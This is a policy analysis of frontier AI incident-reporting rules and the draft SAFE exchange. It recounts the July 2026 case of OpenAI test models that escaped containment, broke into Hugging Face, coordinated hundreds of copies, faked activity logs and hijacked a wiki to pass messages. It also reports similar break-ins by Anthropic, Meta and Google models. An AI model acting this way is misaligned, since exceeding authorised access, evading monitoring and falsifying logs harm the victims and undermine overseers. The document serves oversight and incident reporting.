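- Has the company tested whether its models can consistently fool the systems that monitor them?

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and a summary to the public. A regulator that asked these questions would probably learn more than one that asked for "a summary of any assessment", since researchers who request information from developers and score the responses have gotten better answers when their questions were specific.

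None of the three schemes requires an independent investigation after an incident. Under the EU Code, developers investigate the causes themselves. In September 2026 California passed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits, a register of auditors and standards for auditors' independence. The laws could make it easier to find a qualified investigator. But as described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they cover whether AI systems comply with state law and do not specifically provide for incident investigations.

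There is also no duty to pass lessons to other developers. The state agencies can forward individual reports to government bodies, but the laws do not list competing companies as recipients. If California reviewed an incident in late January 2027, the lesson might not appear in an official summary until January 2028, and the state would have to omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. New York's new office can consider additional rules on post-incident information and on "sharing plans and protocols", so it may be able to address part of this gap without another law.

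### How many reports regulators have received

California has not yet published an official figure for incident reports. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

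The first report may not answer that question, because a total of zero would be consistent with either answer. If the total is one or two, even an anonymous summary may identify the company. The state could make the report more useful by stating how many submissions it received from the public and how many submissions overall it judged not to qualify.

New York's first summary is due a year later. Authorities in the EU have received at least one notification, from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

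### GovAI's proposals and the case against them

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argued in September that these laws do not reliably bring incidents to light. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara, observes that the public learned of the recent ones from researchers, government testers, AI developers and the companies their agents had broken into. Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

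1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports.
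7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

In California, the second recommendation would achieve little without the first. Most failures in testing hurt nobody, so a developer could still leave them out of its reports even if the law explicitly mentioned testing. Better tracing of AI agents would help identify the developer after an attack. The company attacked may be unable to tell whose agent it was, and the developer may not know that its agent attacked anyone.

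The recommendation on data deals with how quickly evidence disappears. According to act legal, information about the events leading up to an incident is scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten before a company realises it matters. The EU Code calls for developers to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that does not help if they have already deleted an agent's activity logs.

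A safe harbor that waived only California's penalty would save a company at most $1 million per violation. But a broad shield against lawsuits would leave victims to bear their own losses. A compromise would bar plaintiffs from using a company's incident report as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways.

The main argument against wider reporting is that it would flood regulators and make companies less willing to share voluntarily, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. Whether it would flood regulators depends on how the law defines a near miss. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 a safeguard stops the agent from doing something forbidden. If each of these counted as a near miss, that developer alone would file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. NASA handles far more aviation reports, but a new state office could hardly investigate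 ten a day from every company.

A narrower definition would avoid most of this. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's network. That would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, none of which was reportable under SB 53. Reporting of less serious near misses could remain voluntary, or developers could report them as a monthly count.

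The concern that mandatory reporting would discourage voluntary sharing is more plausible. If near misses became reportable, a developer's warning to its rivals would also show when it knew about the problem, and therefore when the legal reporting period began. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating a prompt warning as evidence of good faith.

However, when disclosure is voluntary, the public can't tell whether companies that report nothing have had incidents. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta has since reported that its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Not all developers oppose stronger laws. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

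### Federal proposals

Two federal proposals on incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Mark Warner's voluntary reporting system, were still pending at the start of December 2026. Like the antitrust bill, they will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

Both state laws let the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report. The federal standards can come from guidance as well as from a law or regulation, so a voluntary system might qualify. A developer that chose to follow that system instead of the state rules would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standards. But a federal system that let companies decide which incidents to report would probably not be strict enough to qualify.

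### What regulators and platforms can each do

A regulator can require incident reports from companies that refuse to join a platform. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and has never completed the OECD's questionnaire, but it probably has to report critical safety incidents to California. The EU can also require reports from a Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

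Regulators can also demand facts that a company would prefer to withhold. Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records about the Hugging Face breach "to little avail". A shared platform would have no more power to compel their release. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, even though the breach did not trigger SB 53.

Regulators can punish developers for false statements as well as for failing to report, whereas the OECD publishes companies' answers without checking that they are true. California and New York forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These bans are not limited to official filings, so they could apply to a developer's answers to a voluntary questionnaire.

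Developers can use a shared platform to warn each other about a jailbreak the day they find it, before anyone is hurt and without deciding whether the jailbreak meets a legal definition. The warning can also reach developers in other countries, where a state agency has no authority.

Platforms can also adapt more quickly than laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 each year, but its review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident would take a new law, whereas the Forum's members could agree among themselves to add a category to their exchange.

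## How the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 became known

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Neither announcement went through a reporting scheme or a shared platform, yet within about two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported similar events of their own.

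### From the break-in to OpenAI's statement

On 16 July, Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords for its systems. The company did not know which model the agent used. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

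At first OpenAI thought it might be a victim. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced this to a hacking test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

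OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered what the models did inside OpenAI, but the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm that this activity and the breach were part of the same incident.

OpenAI's first statement left out a lot, and by 24 July other AI executives were pressing for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets apparently related to the test they were taking.

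OpenAI added seven points to its statement the next day. It disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Reuters reported that one of the companies involved was Modal, which runs other companies' software on its computers. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face then corrected its own description of the breach to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself. The models had got in through an application that one of Modal's customers had left exposed.

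| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | JFrog, a software company | A flaw in JFrog's software that the models had exploited inside OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | A break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Each other | Evidence that they were investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | Its models' responsibility |
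| By 23 July | OpenAI | European Commission | A notification, with contents not made public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | The public | A technical account of the break-in |
| 27 July | Anthropic | Three organisations and a testing partner | Break-ins by its Claude models |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The public | The models' use of four accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | The three Claude break-ins |
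| August | Meta | The public | Its model's entry into another organisation's systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately two research groups | The public | OpenAI's technical report and an outside study of the models' behaviour |
| September | Google | The public | Its Gemini models' entry into companies' systems |

### What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests because of OpenAI's statement. It began the review on 23 July, suspended all such tests that day and had identified three break-ins by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the public announcement to 30 July and reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected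 to the internet.

The earliest break-in happened in April, so it went undisclosed for about three months. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything wrong. Those two could not have warned anyone, even if they were willing to go public.

Anthropic urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Meta disclosed its incident in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. It is unclear whether Anthropic's appeal prompted either disclosure. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported a separate incident.

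Public incident databases added little information. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in a way that suggests all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face, although only OpenAI's did.

### Whether the companies used a members-only exchange

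OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but there is no public sign that they used its exchange. Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's public statement, not to a private warning. When describing its initial response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, JFrog and several outside advisers but not the Forum.

On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the JFrog software in its research systems. It reported the flaw to JFrog the next day and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. If it had also told the other Forum members on 6 July, Anthropic could have started its review 17 days earlier.

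However, OpenAI's staff had not yet understood what they had found. In late May, one team had seen models passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that those leading the response in early July did not know how significant the models' communication was. A developer can warn its competitors about a near miss only if its own staff recognise it and tell the people who can act on it.

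OpenAI's report to JFrog used an older channel, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the company that makes the product. JFrog can then send a fix to all its customers, including companies that have nothing to do with AI. This works well for product flaws, but the report would not have told other AI developers that their models might cheat on a test by attacking outsiders.

### How California and the EU responded

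California did not require a report of the breach because it fell below SB 53's threshold. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That explanation leaves out that the breach was a loss of control as well as a cyberattack, since no person had told the models to attack Hugging Face. SB 53 covers a loss of control if someone dies or is injured. The office was probably right about the law, but this means the law did not cover the clearest warning California had received since it took effect.

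European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, but he declined to discuss the details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI had already made its public statement by then.

It is unclear whether EU law required the notification. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market. OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part, including by copying private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. It is harder to argue that the exemption covers a model already on sale.

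After the Commission gained enforcement powers in August, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

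The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. It has also asked whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organisation. Officials may learn much more from the companies' answers than from the public accounts, but other developers will not necessarily see those answers.

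### What the accounts taught other developers

Hugging Face said in its first notice that its staff had asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and advised other companies to have one ready before they need it. OpenAI soon gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work.

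OpenAI's August report and the article that accompanied it were more useful to developers that run similar tests. They included several specific findings:

- OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with one another, so developers should give models a safe way to stop when a task looks impossible.
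- Models attacked the surrounding systems far less often, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

A developer could act on any of these within weeks. Developers could also copy OpenAI's rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

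None of this detail would fit in a short incident form, and OpenAI was unlikely to have it ready within the 15 days that California allows for a report. The technical report came 36 days after the first statement. Other developers needed the first statement to know that they should check their own tests, but they could not know what to change until the technical report came out.

### What the accounts left out

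OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study how its models had behaved. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the two groups spent six days at the company and found that about 700 copies of the models had worked together. Mission Local reports that the models had also faked parts of their activity logs, which matters to any developer that relies on such logs to find out what went wrong.

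OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the first signs of trouble had appeared in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated and fixed the failure. The public therefore has only OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the models in time.

The company's account of its own decisions is also incomplete. The company concedes that some early signs should have prompted a faster response, but its technical report says it is reviewing the processes involved separately. The report also doesn't name all the affected services. The models used a customer's account to keep their files on a storage service run by a company the report calls "Organization 1."

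Hugging Face could describe what the models did in its systems but had not named the software they used to get out of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI named the software the day after Hugging Face published its account. A report to a regulator from either company alone would have been incomplete.

### If Hugging Face had said nothing

There is a good case that voluntary disclosure worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended, and OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. Both then published far more than any reporting law required. These disclosures led Anthropic to find three break-ins it had missed, and two organisations learned that Claude had been in their systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

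The opposing view is that the breach became known only because the victim was able to detect it and chose to disclose it. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI tools, but two of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered noticed nothing.

If Hugging Face had stayed silent, OpenAI would probably still have found out. The alert of 19 July came from activity in OpenAI's own systems, and the stolen credentials would have led it to Hugging Face the next day. The two companies could then have settled the matter privately. JFrog would have received its reports, and the Commission might have received a notification, but California would have had no legal right to one.

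Everyone else depended on public announcements to learn of the breach. Anthropic began its review because of a public statement by OpenAI, which OpenAI might not have made if Hugging Face had not already announced the break-in. Without it, Claude's April break-in could have remained unnoticed in old test records.

In another OpenAI incident, no victim spoke up. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it. OpenAI filed an EU incident report, but the Commission has not said when it was filed.

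OpenAI's long technical report on Hugging Face had come out ten days earlier, while the wiki incident was still undisclosed. A company can be open about an incident the public already knows about and still not disclose another. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks.

Disclosure also led to legal and political scrutiny. Alabama and California's attorney general opened investigations, watchdog groups called for a congressional investigation, and Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under federal computer crime law. A developer that finds an old break-in and knows the victim never noticed it may therefore hesitate to disclose it. Meta and Google disclosed their incidents anyway, but a developer could avoid the decision by never searching its old test records.

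## The Shared AI Findings Exchange, a draft reporting agreement

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, a group of technology companies proposed a common system for reporting such events. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, and turn recurring failures into advice for others. It is still a draft and does not yet bind any company.

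The companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched on 27 July to develop open tools for AI security. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version of the agreement, according to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The foundation published the draft for comment and took over the alliance on 2 September.

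Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, SAFE would require its members to report. It would also admit far more kinds of organisation. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, companies that use AI, their customers, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and providers of testing, hosting and cloud services. Government and standards bodies could take part only as observers.

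### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of reportable event:

- an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

None of these requires an injury or a minimum amount of damage. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but it would clearly have counted under SAFE.

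The third kind of event depends on what the operator suspects. Suppose an agent spends six hours guessing passwords on a bank's server and never gets in. If an engineer becomes suspicious after an hour and lets the agent continue, the company has to report the attempt. If nobody is watching, the company never becomes suspicious and the attempt is at most a near miss. A company that supervises its agents closely could therefore have more to report than a careless one.

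The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report a break-in even if it had believed the environment was simulated, though it could offer that belief as an explanation. This rule would have applied to Anthropic's break-ins, which happened during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Without the rule, a company could treat such an incident as a minor testing problem and not disclose it.

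Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it never makes the news. He also says the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to catalogue and no patch to issue.

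The number of reports SAFE receives depends heavily on which near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* states that its broad definition is not ready for practical use. Under a broad rule, SAFE could face the same flood of minor reports as a regulator, since Uber alone runs more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

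### What members would keep, and how SAFE would review it

A member would have to preserve a record of each incident, including the prompts, the agent's traces (step-by-step records of what it did), its requests to other software, the credentials and permissions it used, and any human approvals. The member would also have to keep the system's logs and settings, note which versions of the model and its safeguards were running, and compile a full timeline.

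Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness is the software around a model that passes its commands to other programs, so it can record everything the agent does. Access to these records would let security experts work out which controls the industry needs.

A reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* gives an example of why the records matter. When an Alibaba agent called ROME escaped its limits during training, a cloud firewall caught it, and the staff at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their own agent only by matching timestamps in the firewall's records against the training records. If either set had been missing, they might have kept looking for an outside attacker.

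Keeping the records is feasible, at least for companies that have already built the tools. Uber has given the alliance a system that reconstructs the full chain of an agent's actions. But a collection of prompts, access rights and credentials would attract thieves, so members would have to cancel any live credentials before storing or sending them.

After an incident, SAFE's reviews would examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, monitoring, the people involved and outside suppliers. Reviewers would also check whether a cloud, testing, data or tool provider had undermined a control the company relied on. A review of Anthropic's incident would have to explain why the model attacked a real target, how the environment came to be online, what the testing partner had misunderstood, and why nobody noticed for about three months. Each problem could need a different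 fix, and retraining the model would address only the first.

For unintended access to real systems, the draft lists several possible recommendations:

- block all outgoing network connections except those that someone has approved
- give each agent a list of permitted targets
- have someone independent check that a test environment is isolated
- monitor the agent's actions in real time
- stop the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do

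The third would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies, which a member's software could apply without anyone reading a report. SAFE would have to check these carefully, because a faulty rule would spread as easily as a good one. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, similarly asked how anyone would validate the alliance's open-source contributions in general.

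### The deadlines applied to an invented incident

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent for maintenance and stores its customers' data with a hosting provider. At 10 a.m. on Thursday 11 February 2027, the company discovers that the agent has broken into a restricted part of the provider's systems and exposed files belonging to 40 of the company's customers. The table uses the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report and assumes each runs from the moment of discovery.

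| Deadline | Date in 2027 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Thursday 11 February | Tells the hosting provider |
| 72 hours | Sunday 14 February, 10 a.m. | Tells the 40 customers |
| Four business days | Thursday 18 February | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Saturday 13 March | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Wednesday 12 May | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

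Nobody has been hurt and the company does not train frontier models, so neither California nor New York would require it to report the incident.

The four business days take a full week because they span a weekend and a US public holiday on 15 February. The hosting provider and the customers already know by then, but other members using the same agent would have to wait for SAFE to receive the report and decide to warn them.

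OpenAI's experience in July shows how much a delay of this length can matter. The company discovered the takeover of its JFrog software on Sunday 5 July. If SAFE had existed and had treated this as a reportable near miss, the report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, the day the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI could therefore have met the deadline without giving anyone a useful warning.

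The longer deadlines would have changed little in July, because OpenAI and Anthropic both went public well within 30 days of discovering what their models had done. But the earliest break-in by an Anthropic model had happened in April, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until the company looked through its old tests in late July. SAFE would help more with such cases if members also had to search their test records regularly.

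### Evidence without immunity

The main objection to SAFE is that it offers companies no safe harbor. Pilots who report to NASA may avoid a penalty, but the alliance has no power to make a similar promise on a regulator's behalf. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so authorities could still investigate a member and victims could still sue it.

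In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A plaintiff could ask for the agent's traces, the timeline and the report to SAFE. The exchange's promise of confidentiality would not by itself protect any of these from a court order.

For serious incidents, the draft adds less legal risk than it may seem to. A US company that expects a lawsuit already has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying any. SAFE adds a written report, due within four business days, when staff may not yet know the cause. An engineer's early guess that a safeguard was badly designed could be wrong and still be used against the company in court.

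Near misses are a bigger problem because companies rarely expect a lawsuit over an event that harmed nobody, so they would normally let the logs expire. Under SAFE, they would keep those logs and describe the failure in writing. If a similar failure later hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could use the earlier report to argue that the company knew of the danger. Without immunity, members therefore have the most reason to withhold the near misses that Krell considers most valuable.

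The drafters answer that security specialists already have a culture of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice president who works on security, told Axios, "There's been very little pushback." But ordinary threat reports usually describe an attack on the company sharing them, while a SAFE report would often describe an attack by the company's own agent on somebody else, which gives its lawyers much more to worry about. The companies with the most to report had also not joined the alliance Soriano was speaking for.

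The draft makes the preliminary public report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that expects a lawsuit could cite this exception to delay publication, and serious incidents are the most likely to lead to lawsuits. The confidential report would then be the company's main duty in the cases the public would most want to know about.

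Existing US law could help a little. An account of how an agent got into another company's network may well qualify for protection under the 2015 cybersecurity law, as long as Congress keeps that law in force. But that protection would not cover the member's liability for the break-in itself.

Stronger protection would have to come from lawmakers. The CircleID commenter, Justin Philip Flores, thinks they would be reluctant to offer immunity after so many AI companies had disclosed failures. Flores also thinks aviation is different because air traffic controllers can see what a pilot does even if the pilot says nothing, whereas the public learned of the recent AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. A common record would be a benefit, but it wouldn't give a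 company that fears a lawsuit a reason to report.

Because SAFE's membership is broad, an organisation that an agent attacked might also belong to it and could file its own report, which would make the developer's failure to report obvious. This only works if the victim notices the attack. Hugging Face did, but two of Anthropic's three victims did not.

### Who would control the findings

The proposal calls for independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. Accascina, a licensed pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues that this is not enough because the draft includes no public, non-commercial custodian like NASA. Governments would be "non-controlling observers", and no international public institution has a role.

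Accascina worries that SAFE's founders will decide what counts as an incident and which evidence matters long before anyone else has a say. He compares this with the management of internet addresses, where companies took the lead from 1998 but the question of who should have authority over the system wasn't settled until 2016. To avoid a repeat, he wants institutions such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons from the start, without having a veto or access to confidential reports.

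He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The organisation involved in an incident could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe. Publication matters because people outside the alliance also build and run AI agents. If only members learn how a failure happens, outsiders will keep repeating it, and their agents may attack members.

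A public custodian could make companies more nervous if they expected it to pass their reports to regulators, although NASA has shown that a public body can keep reports confidential. Accascina's proposals on publication are easier to adopt because they don't depend on who runs the exchange.

Nvidia's financial interests are another reason for strong independent governance. Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii* reports that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, so it now owns two of the five named drafters. Nvidia is also a major investor in OpenAI. If SAFE had to review another incident like the one in July, Nvidia would own the victim and have a financial interest in the company whose models attacked it. Moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation reduces Nvidia's formal control, but SAFE would also need rules that keep people with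 conflicts of interest out of its reviews.

### Who has joined, and who has not

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, including Microsoft, Intel, Visa, BlackRock and Capital One. Mistral, which has never completed the OECD's questionnaire, is also a member. But members have not agreed to SAFE's reporting duties, which are still a proposal, so the size of the alliance does not show how many companies would report an incident.

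Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own models before the draft appeared. Many companies that mainly use AI agents or sell security products joined quickly, perhaps because they have less to disclose and can learn more from other members' reports.

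Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference in Prague that hundreds more organisations were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Asked why OpenAI was not a member, he said only that some big companies had not signed up. He accepted that commercial pressures would always lead some members to ask whether sharing was in their interest, and said the alliance's success would depend on its participants.

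Anthropic's stated reason for staying out has little to do with incident reporting. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Dario Amodei was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all models. SAFE is supposed to treat open and proprietary systems equally, but the alliance also promotes open AI, and Weatherford said Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. A company could therefore support SAFE and still not want to join the alliance.

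This explanation fits OpenAI and Google less well. Both signed an open letter in favour of open-source AI that led to the alliance, Tech.eu notes, citing TechCrunch. They can also share information through Defense Factory, a cybersecurity consortium that OpenAI runs and whose supporters include Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

These companies do work with Nvidia. OpenAI is helping it with OpenShell, software that confines agents to a closed environment, and Anthropic supports a wider Nvidia project to contain rogue agents. But working on a shared tool reveals little about a company's own failures, so it is much easier than reporting incidents.

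In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. Since then, there has been no public sign of a final text, a start date or a report from any member.

### How SAFE compares with earlier channels

The Linux Foundation says that no widely adopted framework exists for sharing AI failures confidentially, but smaller channels do. The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which anyone can submit an incident, and much of its material comes from news reports. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use, so a near miss inside a company's test environment would not normally appear there.

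AI Incident Sharing is closer to what the alliance proposes. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched it in October 2024. Organisations can confidentially report attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them, and MITRE shares anonymised information with trusted contributors. MITRE has no commercial stake in the reports, so it has some of the independence that Accascina says SAFE lacks.

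Neither channel obliges companies to report. SAFE would require them to, and would also set deadlines, rules on evidence and a common method of review. But it would also be one more place to send a report, besides MITRE, Defense Factory and the Frontier Model Forum. If three companies reported the same failure to three different exchanges, each custodian might treat it as an isolated case. SAFE's drafters could reduce that risk by agreeing with MITRE on common categories and exchanging de-identified reports.

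## The planned standards authority and the voluntary commitments of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the largest AI developers made plans and promises that would add rules or outside checks to voluntary disclosure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to hiring outside auditors. Ten signed a declaration in Paris in November on sharing information about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. No law requires any of this, so it depends on companies keeping their promises, and their record of doing so since 2023 is mixed.

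### A self-regulatory body on the FINRA model

The plan grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

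The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information reported in September that they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December none had announced a launch.

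The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises US brokerage firms.

FINRA's Rule 4530 requires a firm to report certain events, such as a customer's written complaint alleging theft, within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of them. Firms also submit figures on customer complaints every quarter. An AI authority could likewise require prompt reports of serious incidents and a regular count of lesser ones. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the OECD's questionnaire gives the public such a count.

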